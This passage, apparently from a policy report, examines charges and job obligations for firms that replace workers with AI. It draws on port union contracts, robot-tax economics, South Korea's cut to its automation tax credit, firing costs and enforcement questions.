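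This money compensates the dockworkers who remain, but not the people who would have worked on the docks if containers had not arrived. Inflation has also erased about nine-tenths of the original royalty's value, so the union has had to win further charges to make up the loss. A token tax of a fixed amount per token would lose value in the same way, but Representative Casar's bill avoids this by taxing a percentage of value.

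### What followed on the West Coast

On the West Coast, a separate union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), gave employers much more freedom. In its Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, the union relaxed rules that had required larger work crews than employers wanted. In return, employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years towards early retirement and guaranteed pay, and promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers. The agreement still let the workforce shrink as those workers retired.

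In 2008 the ILWU accepted the employers' right to automate terminals in exchange for better benefits. The contract also supports workers with a pay guarantee and training, according to *Technology Automation Fact Sheet 5* (2025) from the Pacific Maritime Association, which represents the employers. The association's *PMA Summary Letter to Los Angeles Board of Harbor Commissioners* (2019) states that the 2008 deal led to automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Labor Notes reports that autonomous trucks and cranes have entirely replaced human operators at the Long Beach terminal.

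The two sides disagree about how this affected employment. S&P Global (2023) describes a video in which the East Coast union claimed that automation had eliminated about 600 dockworkers' jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach. The shipping company Maersk replied with employers' figures showing that the number of dockworkers in the two ports had grown from 7,331 in 2019 to 7,550 in 2022. These figures don't disprove the union's claim, because they include conventional terminals and anyone paid for even one hour, and because the pandemic had brought a surge in imports.

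Both claims could be true. An automated terminal can need fewer people per container and still offer more work if it attracts enough cargo, some of it from competitors.

Cargo has continued to grow. APM Terminals' *2025 Annual Impact Report* shows a 62% increase since 2023 at the company's partly automated Los Angeles terminal, although 2023 was a weak year for imports. TraPac, which runs an automated terminal in Los Angeles, has ordered nine more stacking cranes from ABB and its partner Kuenz. West Coast ILWU dockworkers earned a record $2.5 billion in total wages in 2025, according to the Pacific Maritime Association, but that partly reflects higher pay and doesn't show that there were more jobs.

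The ILWU has since tried to regain some control over staffing. Its 2022 contract sets the number of mechanics at automated terminals, but S&P Global reports that the union failed to win larger crews for some equipment at conventional terminals.

### Hyundai's humanoid robots

Hyundai plans to use about 25,000 humanoid robots in Hyundai and Kia factories around the world (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*). The robot, Atlas, is made by Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai now fully owns. In June 2026, Hyundai's Korean union was preparing to threaten a strike to win job protection against the robots (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*).

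Workers went on strike the following month. Carscoops' headline, *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker Its Own Workers Went On* (2026), presents the strike as an attempt to stop the robot maker. But Hyundai said that the union's current demands concerned pay and working conditions, and that the first Atlas robots would appear only at a US factory, in 2028 (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*).

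Hyundai's Korean union is powerful and could easily count the robots in the company's Korean factories. But Hyundai is training its humanoid robot, Atlas, at its plant in Georgia, where a Korean contract would not apply. ITIF's *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* argues that slower adoption at home can push investment to places where firms can automate faster. The think tank favours rapid automation. Hyundai may have chosen Georgia for other reasons, but a strict job rule in Korea would give it another reason to expand abroad.

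### Which of these conditions office work shares

Dockworkers can count cranes and see whether anyone is operating them. Software is harder to monitor, and the USMX contract has different rules for it. Port clerks record containers, plan how to load ships and keep time sheets, and the contract bars employers from using automation or AI for clerical functions. It also gives selected clerks read-only access to the terminal's software, so they can see who has changed information and request an audit if a machine seems to be doing their work. An insurer could give its claims handlers similar access, but they would need to know which uses of AI were allowed.

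The clerical rules also preserve some duplicated work. When a trucking company books an appointment online, a clerk must still enter or confirm it in the terminal's own system. Clerks must also watch live as each truck passes through the gate, to check that it matches the booking. These checks may catch errors, but a similar rule to keep office workers employed could use up much of the savings from AI.

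Dockworkers can enforce their contract because they can stop trade. Their three-day strike shut down container shipping on two coasts. Few office workers have that leverage, and only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union. Automation can also weaken a strike, which Labor Notes gives as one reason port employers want it. If AI handled most of an insurer's claims, a strike by the remaining staff might barely interrupt the business. Office workers would therefore need to win protection early, as the ILA did by securing a ban on full automation in its 2018 contract.

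The ILA can also put pressure on terminals where its members have never done all the work. When a terminal in Charleston opened with state employees operating the cranes, the union sued two shipping companies that used it. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the lawsuit was a lawful way to preserve union work. The union had leverage because the shipping companies needed its members at other ports. A union would find it much harder to put similar pressure on an AI-native firm, because the firm's customers would rarely depend on the workers it had undercut.

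Port employers can't easily move their work abroad, because much of the cargo has to arrive near the people who will buy it. Where ports face more competition, even the ILA has made concessions. Since 2015, the union and employers have cut the combined charge on Caribbean cargo at several southern ports from $5.10 a ton to 55 cents, because the full charge made it harder for carriers using ILA labour to compete. A company can move a claims department to another country more easily than it can move a port, or it can buy the finished service from a company there.

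Government offices are the most similar to the ports, because about a third of American public employees belong to unions and a city can't easily move its permit office abroad. Private call centres and insurers have neither constraint, and they are among the employers most likely to replace clerks with AI.

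## Is there an economic case for charging firms that automate?

Dockworkers won their staffing rules because they could close the ports. A government that wanted similar rules for insurers and call centres would need to explain why firms, left alone, automate too much. Economists have offered several explanations in a debate that began over robot taxes. Most of these explanations support a small or temporary charge on automation, and one supports a large charge, but almost none supports requiring a firm that automates to hire someone.

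### The tax advantage of machines

A firm usually pays payroll tax on a worker's wage but not on the cost of a machine. Some tax systems also let the firm deduct a machine's whole price from its taxable profit in the year of purchase, instead of spreading the deduction over several years.

The following example assumes a payroll tax of 8%, a profit tax of 21% and interest of 5%. A clerk earns $50,000 a year. A machine that costs $236,000 and lasts five years could do the same work, at a yearly cost of about $52,000 including interest. Before tax, the clerk is cheaper by about $2,000. After tax, the yearly costs are:

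| Tax rules | Clerk | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| No payroll tax, write-off over five years | $39,500 | $42,000 |
| Payroll tax, write-off over five years | $42,660 | $42,000 |
| Payroll tax, immediate write-off | $42,660 | $41,010 |

The payroll tax makes the machine $660 cheaper than the clerk, and the immediate write-off increases the difference to $1,650. The firm replaces the clerk even though the machine uses more resources. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites research that finds this kind of "inefficient automation" under existing tax codes. The effective US tax on robots was only 1.8% after the 2017 tax reform, according to *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017, revised 2020).

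The argument is weaker for AI. A firm that rents AI deducts the fee just as it deducts wages, so an immediate write-off helps it only if the data centre's owner passes on the benefit. The payroll tax still favours AI over workers, but AI may be so cheap that firms would automate without it. If AI costing $15,000 could replace the clerk who costs $60,000, an 8% payroll tax would account for about $4,400 of the $45,000 saving.

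Governments could also remove the advantage directly by cutting payroll taxes or slowing write-offs. South Korea took the second approach when it reduced its tax incentives for automation. A charge per displaced job is a poor substitute, because AI-native firms have no jobs to displace and would keep the advantage.

Bill Gates makes a different fiscal argument, that a robot tax should replace the revenue lost when workers lose their jobs. Rebelo and colleagues reply that in their model automation raises output and total tax revenue, so there is no lost revenue to replace. Their reply assumes the government can tax the new income, which would be harder if much of it went to AI companies abroad.

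### Workers who cannot retrain

Rebelo and colleagues find a case for taxing robots, but only for a few decades. In their model, robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. People choose an occupation before they start work and can't change it later.

The government wants to help routine workers, but it can see only what people earn, not what kind of worker they are. If it supports everyone with a low income, a non-routine worker could work only a few hours, earn that same income and collect the support. A robot tax narrows the gap between the two groups' wages, which makes this less tempting and lets the government be more generous to routine workers.

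The best tax rate in the model is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the second decade and 0.6% in the third. It then falls to zero, because the people who chose routine work before robots became cheap will have retired. Supporting routine wages any longer would encourage young people to train for jobs that robots can do.

This plan depends on the government keeping a promise not to tax robots again. The government would always be tempted to break that promise to help whoever was doing routine work at the time. Young people who expected a new tax would have less reason to learn other skills.

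The plan also depends on young people knowing which occupations are safe from automation. AI makes this harder to know because it can do much of the work of programmers and analysts. If AI kept automating occupations that people had thought safe, each generation might need protection, and the case for a tax could last longer than the model implies.

### Taxes that reduce inequality

*Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports that the economists Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimate a robot tax should be between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. They used existing estimates of how robots had changed wages in each fifth of the US income distribution to calculate how large a tax those changes would justify, without modeling how robots replace people. One study they drew on found that adding one robot per 1,000 workers between 1990 and 2007 had lowered wages by about 0.4%.

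The robot tax is small partly because governments have other ways to redistribute income, such as the income tax. Costinot and Werning also think the robot tax could fall as robots spread, because each further robot may have less effect on inequality. According to *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, Thümmel instead concludes that a government should subsidise robots while they are rare and tax them once they become cheap and inequality grows.

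These estimates are based on machines that mostly hurt lower-paid workers. If AI instead lowered the wages of well-paid office workers, it might reduce inequality, and a government that cared about inequality would have less reason to tax it.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, show how this could change as AI improves. Their model divides people into cognitive and manual workers and assumes that AI lowers cognitive wages relative to manual wages. As long as cognitive workers are better off, AI narrows the gap between the groups, so the best policy in the model is to subsidise AI and tax traditional machinery. Once AI has lowered cognitive wages enough for cognitive workers to consider manual jobs, the best policy is to tax AI and subsidise both traditional machinery and manual work.

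The model doesn't show how high the tax should be or whether office workers have reached that point. It implies that the latter could be checked by looking at whether people are leaving desk jobs because manual work has become more attractive.

### The lost-demand argument

A much larger charge follows from the idea that automation reduces consumer spending as well as jobs. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that people who lose their jobs spend less, and that a firm that automates keeps all of the savings on wages while other firms bear most of the lost sales.

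The demand lost for each automated job is

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the yearly wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of the lost wage that new jobs, benefits or other sources replace. If the industry has N equal firms, each bears ℓ/N of the loss and its rivals bear the rest. The tax that makes a firm take the whole loss into account is therefore

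ℓ(1 − 1/N)

Suppose an industry has seven firms, each with 100 clerks who cost $60,000 a year. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs replace 30% of their pay. Each automated job then reduces the industry's yearly sales by ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 × $60,000, or $21,000. The firm that automates the job loses $3,000 of those sales and its six rivals lose the other $18,000, so the right tax is $18,000 a year for each automated job.

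As in the earlier example of a firm with 100 clerks, AI saves $45,000 on each job before integration costs, which rise steadily to $90,000 for the hundredth job. The results for each firm are:

| Policy | Jobs automated | Change in yearly profit compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 47 | +$140,000 |
| $18,000 tax, with the revenue shared equally among the firms | 27 | +$320,000 |
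| $18,000 tax, with the revenue spent outside the industry | 27 | −$160,000 |

Without a tax, all seven firms would earn more if they stopped automating at 27 jobs. But each gains by automating more whatever the others do, so a voluntary agreement would break down. The tax solves this problem, although the firms are better off only if they get the money back. If the government gave the money to displaced workers instead, their spending would replace some of the lost demand, and the right tax would be lower.

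The $18,000 figure depends heavily on how quickly displaced workers find other work. If they replaced 90% of their pay, the tax would be about $2,600. If they replaced all of it, the tax would be zero, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, the formula would produce a subsidy. In the past, workers who lost their jobs have often seen their earnings fall sharply and stay low for a long time, but nobody knows whether AI will have the same effect.

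The basic model also assumes that wages are fixed, that the industry faces no foreign competition and that firms' owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. The last assumption makes little difference in this example. If owners spent half their profits on those products, each firm would automate 44 jobs without a tax, still far more than 27. Foreign competition could matter more, because a tax in one country might push automation abroad.

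Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where mass layoffs and falling profits occur together, since cost-saving technology would normally raise profits. They accept that job losses are not yet large enough for this pattern to appear.

Other spending could also make up for what displaced workers no longer buy. Bayraktar's *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds that this spending would offset most of the loss, though less of the profit from AI returns as spending when a few people own most of the shares.

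Central banks might help by cutting interest rates. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026) studies how a central bank should respond when AI reduces the demand for labour and wages are slow to fall. If lower rates could restore spending, they would be a better remedy than slowing useful automation, but a central bank has little room to cut when rates are already close to zero.

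### Payments between firms

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) comes closer to supporting a job obligation. It models service firms in one region, such as law offices and design studios. Each firm can keep a team of specialists who work with AI, or let AI replace much of the team. Keeping the team earns the firm more on each sale, but the salaries are a fixed cost, so the team pays for itself only if the firm has enough customers.

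Teams spend much of their pay locally, while the fees for AI leave the region. If every firm keeps its team, local spending can be high enough to support them all. If every firm automates, the market shrinks and no firm can afford to rebuild its team alone, even though all of them earned more when they had teams. Unlike the seven firms in the previous example, which would automate too much whatever they expected of one another, a firm here would keep its team if it expected the others to do the same.

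The remedy is a payment from automated firms to firms that keep their teams. Suppose 60 of 100 firms have teams and the regulator wants to make a team worth $100,000 more to a firm. Each of the 40 automated firms pays $60,000, and each of the 60 others receives $40,000. Both sides total $2.4 million, so the scheme needs no public money. The payments stop once every firm has a team again. China has a similar system for electric cars, in which carmakers that sell too few buy credits from those that sell more. These purchases totaled 10.9 billion yuan in 2021.

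This only works within limits. If AI is more profitable than a team even in a busy market, a temporary payment can't bring the teams back. If too few teams are left, rebuilding them may cost more than it is worth. The calculation also leaves out the AI supplier's profits. That makes sense for a city that buys its AI from elsewhere, but less so for the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

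### Other ways to share the gains

A tax on an input gives firms a reason to produce things in a more expensive way. In the earlier example, a levy high enough to stop the firm from automating would prevent a saving of $45,000 a year. If the firm automated, the government could tax part of the saving and give it to the clerk. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published a theorem in 1971 showing that, in general, a government should not tax the goods that firms use in production if it has enough other taxes. The robot tax in Rebelo and colleagues' model is an exception because the government in the model can't tax routine and non-routine workers separately.

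Nakatani and Miyamoto, in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, find that the best long-run robot tax is zero, because the lost investment outweighs the benefit of redistribution. If machines can easily replace unskilled workers, the best policy in their model is a higher consumption tax, with the extra revenue going to those workers. Otherwise, the best policy is lower taxes on consumption and unskilled wages, though displaced workers may still end up worse off. The model compares only the long-run results of each tax, so it can't rule out the temporary tax that Rebelo and colleagues recommend.

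Governments could also tax the people who gain from AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a tax on workers whose skills complement AI. In the model, this tax could keep the workers AI replaces at their earlier wage, but the rate would have to change as AI improved.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a survey of such policies, finds that a token tax could at first reduce inequality more than a general tax on capital, because so few people own AI companies. The tax would become less effective as AI software became abundant and income went to whoever supplied the scarcer inputs, which would be computer chips and robots or human labour. If AI could do all essential work, the paper proposes a basic income funded by capital taxes, or giving everyone a share of capital that they could not sell. Capital taxes would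 probably need international cooperation to stop owners from moving their wealth abroad.

Profit taxes and a basic income share the gains from automation but don't necessarily slow it down. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' model, firms automate just as much with either policy as without it. Someone who accepts the lost-demand argument would therefore still want a charge on automation itself.

A charge on firms that automate needs a definition of automation. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the electricity that powers a search engine counts as AI-related if people's searches produce data that trains AI models. Workplace software raises the same problem, because a spreadsheet, an AI system and an old program with a new AI feature could all save an insurer the same hour of a clerk's time.

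### From a charge to a duty to hire

The arguments imply very different charges. The table applies them to the AI that costs $15,000 a year and replaces a $60,000 clerk, treating the yearly cost of AI like the price of a robot:

| Argument | Charge per year |
|---|---|
| Long-run efficiency | None |
| Reducing inequality, judging by the past effects of robots | $150–$555 |
| Protecting workers who can't retrain | $765 at first, falling to nothing |
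| Lost demand, if workers replace 90% of their pay | About $2,600 |
| Lost demand, if workers replace 30% of their pay | $18,000 |

Most of these arguments support a charge far below Mississippi's top rate of $10,000 per displaced job, though the last supports a higher one. None of the charges would stop the firm from automating a job that saves it $45,000. The $18,000 charge would affect decisions about jobs that are harder to automate, where the saving is smaller.

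An $18,000 levy would create few new jobs. With recruitment costs of $5,000 a year, it would add a job only for someone who produced between $47,000 and $65,000 a year.

The lost-demand argument supports letting firms hire instead of paying the charge. A firm that creates an additional job at the same wage, for someone who would otherwise be out of work, restores the spending that automation removed. But a job at another firm or in a public programme would do this just as well, and a strict duty to hire could cost far more than the harm it prevents. In the earlier example, where the new worker would produce only $10,000, hiring would cost the firm about three times the $18,000 charge, so the duty would effectively ban automating the job.

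The argument about workers who can't retrain gives more support to a headcount floor, since a floor can keep existing staff in work. But the firm chooses whom to keep, and it would probably keep the people who adapt most easily and let go of those who most need protection.

Representative Casar's bill, which would tax AI and pay for jobs in fields such as construction and care, is the closest match among the American proposals. Its starting rates of 2% and 3% are similar to Costinot and Werning's estimates for robots, and Growiec and colleagues would subsidise manual work if AI pushed office wages down far enough. Faivre and Cen also point out that Congress can pass major tax changes by a simple majority, whereas a law that only required firms to hire would probably need 60 votes in the Senate.

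## How much would such obligations slow the adoption of AI?

At the rates in the American bills, a charge on AI would probably slow its adoption only a little, because AI that can do a whole job saves far more than the charge would cost. The effect could be larger, as South Korea's experience with robots suggests. Firms there installed far fewer robots after the government made them about 2% more expensive. But Norwegian firms seem to have bought more automation equipment when a tax made workers more expensive, and a job obligation could have the same effect.

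### South Korea's cut in its automation credit

Since 2002, South Korea has let firms subtract part of the price of automated equipment from their corporation tax. Until 2017 the credit was 7% for small firms, 5% for medium-sized firms and 3% for large ones. In 2018 a new government cut the rate to 3% for medium-sized firms and 1% for large ones, and left small firms at 7%. A medium-sized firm that bought a $100,000 robot got $3,000 back instead of $5,000. The Korea Times' *Don't tax the robot* gives the same rates, but ITIF describes a cut from 7% to 3% for large firms, which combines the small firms' rate with the new rate for medium-sized ones.

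In a chapter of *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, Braun (2026) and coauthors Cho, Holtmann, Koch and Langenmayr evaluated the reform. They first compared robot installations in Korean industries with those in the same Japanese industries from 2014 to 2021. After the reform, Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots a year than the comparison with Japan would predict. (The chapter's introduction gives 28%, but its results table implies 30%.) When they estimated the drop as a number of robots rather than a percentage, they got 547 per industry per year, which was not quite statistically significant.

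They also compared industries within Korea and found that installations fell further where more firms had lost part of the credit. Relative to earlier levels, installations in the industries with the most firms affected ended up about 76% below those in the industries with the fewest.

The economists matched individual companies that had lost part of the credit with similar companies that hadn't. They could compare firms of about the same size because small companies in large business groups didn't qualify for the small-firm rate. Company accounts don't list robots separately, so the comparison covers all investment in fixed assets. Annual investment at the affected firms fell by nearly 3% of their total assets, compared with an average investment rate of 6%.

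The response depended on whether a firm could easily raise money, which the economists inferred from its size and age:

| Effect of the smaller credit | All affected firms | Older, larger firms | Younger, smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment, as a share of assets | −2.8 points | No clear change | −5.5 points |
| Number of employees | No clear change (+2%) | +4% | No clear change (+2%) |
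| Spending on staff | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The average effect on employment could be anything from a 1% fall to a 5% rise. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, states in its abstract that affected firms increased employment. The table in the later version supports that only for firms with easy access to finance. Even at those firms, spending on staff did not clearly rise, so the extra workers were probably low-paid.

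Those firms' sales also grew about 6% more than those of similar unaffected firms. Braun concludes that the old credit had encouraged wasteful purchases of robots, but the evidence for this is weak. The reform had almost no effect on these firms' total investment, so it is hard to attribute their better results to a change in what they bought.

### Why such a small change had such a large effect

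The reform raised the after-credit price of a robot by about 2%, from 95% to 97% of the list price for a medium-sized firm and from 97% to 99% for a large one. A 30% fall in purchases is about 14 times as large as that increase.

Other tax changes have had large effects too. Braun calculates that letting a firm deduct 40% of a machine's price in the first year would be worth about $1,800 on a $100,000 robot, slightly less than the $2,000 that Korean firms lost. Braun cites a study by Eichfelder and colleagues in which investment fell by 17–20% when a government abolished a deduction of that size.

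Korea may also have had many robot projects that barely paid for themselves. According to ITIF, the country had 1,012 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023. Firms had presumably automated the most profitable tasks first, so a small rise in price could make many of the remaining projects unprofitable. Firms short of cash had another reason to cut back, because the credit reduced the tax they owed in the year of purchase.

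But the price change was probably not the only cause. In the same year, the government cut its credit for safety equipment by two points and made research credits less generous for large firms. Managers may have expected more such cuts. Only about a quarter of large firms claimed the automation credit, though they may have been the ones buying most of the robots. Korean installations also began to fall in 2017, after the government announced the cut but before it took effect. If the smaller credit had been the only cause, firms should have hurried to buy robots that year.

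### Delay, relocation or cancellation

Installations in Korea stayed low relative to Japan through 2021, when the data end. Investment by affected firms partly recovered in 2019 and 2020 but fell behind again in 2021. Installations should have recovered strongly after the delay if firms had merely postponed their purchases, so some firms seem to have cancelled projects or postponed them for at least four years.

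The study provides little evidence about relocation. It uses the accounts of companies in Korea, which would not show a robot bought for a factory in Vietnam. Affected firms did not cut their Korean staff, so they probably did not move whole factories abroad. But the comparison leaves out companies with operating profits above 300 billion won (about $230 million), which are the most likely to have foreign factories, because their general tax rate changed in the same year.

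### Firing costs

A charge for each displaced job works much like severance pay, which many countries already require. Coatanlem and Coste (2025) collected 250 restructuring plans by large companies and estimated the cost of cutting staff in months of average salary. The cost was 31 months in Germany, seven in the United States, and only two or three in Denmark and Switzerland.

If the clerk's $60,000 salary in the earlier examples is average, dismissing the clerk would cost $155,000 in Germany and $35,000 in the United States. An AI system that saved $45,000 a year would take about three and a half years to repay the German cost and nine months to repay the American one. Mississippi's proposed charge of $10,000 a year would take 12 years to add up to the $120,000 difference between the two countries.

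*Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (Canton, 2026) finds in survey data from OECD countries that those with stricter dismissal rules use less AI. The pattern is clearest among large established firms, while young and fast-growing firms adopt more AI. The link is weaker for digital tools that a firm can add without reorganising its staff, which suggests that the cost of reorganisation is part of the explanation. A Dutch article, *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen* (Canton, 2026), argues that dismissal protection could slow AI's spread even in the Netherlands, one of the EU's most innovative countries.

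EESC (2026), a note from an EU advisory body, reports that 42% of Danish firms used AI in 2025, compared with only 5% of Romanian ones. Denmark's low firing costs may have helped, but the countries differ in many other ways, and Denmark's wealth and the skills of its workforce may also have contributed. Among European firms that had considered AI and not adopted it, 71% cited a lack of expertise and 53% were unsure of the legal consequences.

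The second of those answers matters for a job obligation. A firm that can't tell whether a regulator will later blame AI for a lost job faces a legal risk as well as a charge, so it might put off using AI even where the charge would be small.

Trade unions distrust the argument for making it easier to dismiss workers. TUAC (2026), which represents unions at the OECD, links the argument's revival to governments' search for policies that seem to promise growth without much public spending.

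### When dearer labour speeds up automation

Employment rules can also push firms towards machines. The clearest example is Norway, where the payroll tax was lower for employers of people in remote areas until a European court ruled against the system. The government began raising the lower rates in 2004. *Taxing Labor* (Ku, Schönberg and Schreiner, 2026) compared firms that faced an average planned increase of about six percentage points with firms that faced almost none.

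Wages did not fall to offset the tax, so the affected firms' labour costs rose. By 2006 they employed about 6% fewer people than they would have without it, because they hired fewer people at existing sites and opened fewer new ones, not because they dismissed more staff. The share of firms importing automation equipment rose by about two percentage points from 23%, though this estimate is imprecise. Firms that already did research increased their spending on it by about 23%. Large firms accounted for the increases in automation and research, while medium-sized firms cut their research.

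The old tax rates unexpectedly returned in 2007, but employment at the affected firms was still about 6% lower on average between 2007 and 2010. Ku and colleagues think the firms had by then reorganised their work around more equipment. The change raised output per worker by about 6%, but it raised productivity by only about 0.4% after accounting for the extra equipment. Workers who stayed got almost no increase in pay.

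Rules on temporary contracts had a similar effect in other European countries. Manera and Uccioli (2024), in *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption*, studied manufacturers in 18 countries between 2000 and 2016. Five of those countries, including Germany and Italy, made it much easier to hire people on temporary contracts. In the long run, the share of innovative firms that only improved their production methods, often to cut labour costs, fell by ten percentage points, and the share introducing new products rose by the same amount. Strict rules on temporary work therefore seem to have encouraged firms to save labour.

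These results are compatible with Canton's. High firing costs discourage a firm from replacing its current employees with machines. But they encourage a firm that is expanding to choose machines over people, since any new employee could be expensive to dismiss later. Some economic studies have found more industrial robots in countries with strong worker protections, while others have found fewer.

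A job obligation could create both incentives. Suppose a firm hires a clerk and thinks there is an even chance it will automate the job after three years. If it would then have to pay $10,000 a year for three years, the obligation adds $15,000 to the expected cost of hiring the clerk. That is about 8% of the $180,000 the clerk costs over the first three years, which is more than the Norwegian tax increase. The firm could avoid this risk by giving the work to AI from the start.

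Whether such a rule discourages hiring depends on which jobs it counts. Mississippi's bill compared a firm's headcount with its headcount in the year before it introduced AI, so a firm that had not yet introduced AI would have had a reason to hire fewer people. A rule that counted only people employed before a fixed date in the past would not make new hires more expensive.

### A charge compared with the saving from AI

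The price of AI depends on how many tokens a job takes. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, processes 10,000 simple insurance claims a year and uses 200,000 tokens on each. At an illustrative average price of $5 per million tokens, the tokens would cost $10,000. Supervision and correcting errors might cost another $5,000, bringing the total to the $15,000 used in the earlier examples. A clerk handling the same claims would cost $60,000.

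Representative Casar's bill would tax the AI company's revenue at 3%. If the company passed on the whole tax, the insurer would pay another $300 a year and still save $44,700. The Korea Times reports that Dario Amodei has also proposed a 3% token tax. Either tax would raise the price of AI by roughly as much as the Korean reform raised the price of robots. Their effect on adoption would be much smaller if most AI projects saved as much as the insurer's, because few would be close to breaking even.

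A charge matters more for tasks where AI saves less money. If each claim took four times as many tokens, the agent would cost $45,000 and save only $15,000. Mississippi's charge would take two thirds of that saving, while the 3% tax would take $1,200.

The firm with 100 clerks in the earlier example had jobs of both kinds, because each further job cost more to integrate. It automated 50 jobs when there was no charge. The table shows how different yearly charges would change that, and how much of the saving from automation the firm would give up:

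| Yearly charge per automated job | Jobs automated | Jobs kept by the charge | Saving given up | Saving given up per job kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 (3% tax on AI) | 49 | 1 | $0 | $0 |
| $10,000 (Mississippi's top rate) | 38 | 12 | $59,400 | $4,950 |
| $18,000 (the lost-demand charge) | 30 | 20 | $171,000 | $8,550 |
| $45,000 or more | 0 | 50 | $1,102,500 | $22,050 |

The saving given up excludes the charge itself, which the government can spend. The first row shows no loss because the fiftieth job only just broke even. Mississippi's top rate would prevent almost a quarter of the automation but lose only about 5% of the savings, because the firm would still automate the jobs where AI saves the most. A duty to hire that worked like a ban would cost much more for each job it kept.

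The charge would delay the automation of some jobs and prevent the automation of others, because cheaper AI would only partly offset it. If the agent's cost halved every year, it would fall from $15,000 to $5,000 in about 19 months. The firm facing Mississippi's charge would then automate 50 jobs, the number it would have automated at the start without the charge. By then, a firm with no charge would have automated 61. Even if AI became free, the firm would automate only 55 jobs with the charge, compared with 66 without it, unless integration also became cheaper.

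### Which firms and countries would fall behind

The Korean credit affected young, small firms most because they had the least cash. But firms can rent AI by the month and need money upfront only for integration, so a tax on tokens would probably strain small firms less than a tax on robots.

A charge per displaced job would mainly slow established employers. An AI-native firm has few jobs to displace, and Canton's results suggest that young firms already adopt AI faster. In the insurance example, the AI agent's work costs $1.50 per claim. An old insurer that automated and paid Mississippi's charge would spend $2.50, while one that kept its clerks would spend $6. The charge would encourage the old insurer to keep some of its clerks, but it would also help new competitors take the business that pays the clerks' wages. A tax on AI use would avoid giving new competitors this advantage, because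 old and new insurers would both pay it.

The same problem arises between countries. In The Korea Times, Robert Atkinson and Kim Se-jin of ITIF argue that a tax on robots or tokens would be especially harmful in Korea, whose working-age population is shrinking. They would raise the investment credit to 10% for firms of every size and use productivity gains to pay for retraining.

Slower adoption doesn't always drive business away. Danish firms are eight times as likely as Romanian firms to use AI, and both countries trade in the European single market. Lower wages can make up for older technology. The risk of losing business is greater for services that customers can easily buy abroad, such as telephone support. A foreign supplier that used AI to process claims for $1.50 each could undercut an insurer's claims department that had to pay $2.50, unless the charge also applied to imported services.

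### The cost of delay and the time it buys

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimates that adopting AI raises output per worker at European firms by about 4%, according to the EESC's summary. If a rule delayed AI by a year at firms that produce a tenth of a country's output, and each would otherwise have gained 4%, national output would be 0.4% lower that year. In a $30 trillion economy, about the size of the United States', that is $120 billion.

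The true loss could be much lower or higher. A charge deters the firms with the least to gain, and many of them would gain less than 4%. But AI has become more capable since the years the study covers, so firms that wait now may give up more. Estimates of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth range from almost nothing to more than two percentage points. In Canton's model, slower adoption also gives companies less reason to develop new technology.

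Aldasoro and colleagues found no harm to employment at the firms that adopted AI. A rule that delayed adoption at all of these firms would therefore have reduced output without saving jobs on average. European Central Bank surveys show that firms using AI to cut labour costs hire fewer people and lay off more, but few firms use it this way. A charge per displaced job would fall on those few firms, while a token tax would also fall on a company using AI to design new products.

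Delay is worth more when displaced workers can't find other jobs, so it is most useful when many people would lose similar jobs at once and least useful when employers are short of staff. If one of the 12 clerks kept on because of Mississippi's charge would otherwise have earned $60,000 elsewhere, the economy loses about $4,950 a year by keeping that clerk in the old job. If the clerk would have been out of work, keeping the job saves the cost of the AI and costs the economy nothing, because the clerk would otherwise have produced nothing.

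How a rule slows adoption also affects who benefits. In Norway, higher labour costs did not make existing staff more likely to be out of work, but they reduced hiring, so most of the harm fell on people looking for a job. In Korea, more expensive robots led some firms to hire more people. A charge on AI is closer to the Korean case, as long as firms don't expect to owe it on new hires.

The 19 months in the example would be enough for a 64-year-old clerk to reach retirement, or for a younger one to complete a training course. A clerk who did neither would face the same dismissal later, perhaps with fewer other jobs available. Braun's data cover firms rather than individual workers, so they can't show what later happened to the people Korean companies hired after the credit was cut.

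## Could an authority enforce the rule, and how would firms get around it?

An authority could enforce a headcount floor with payroll records that governments already collect. A charge on jobs lost to AI would be much harder to enforce, because the authority would have to know why each job disappeared, and employers have so far been unwilling to say. Firms could get around either rule by changing when they cut staff, whom they count as staff, or which company does the work. Legislators can block most of these routes, but doing so usually means adding paperwork or charging some firms that haven't replaced any workers.

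### What triggers the duty

The Mississippi and New York charges would apply when technology eliminates a job. A headcount floor applies when staff numbers fall below it, and a token tax applies when a company sells AI. An authority can check staff numbers in payroll records and sales in company accounts. It can also see that a job has ended, but not whether technology eliminated it.

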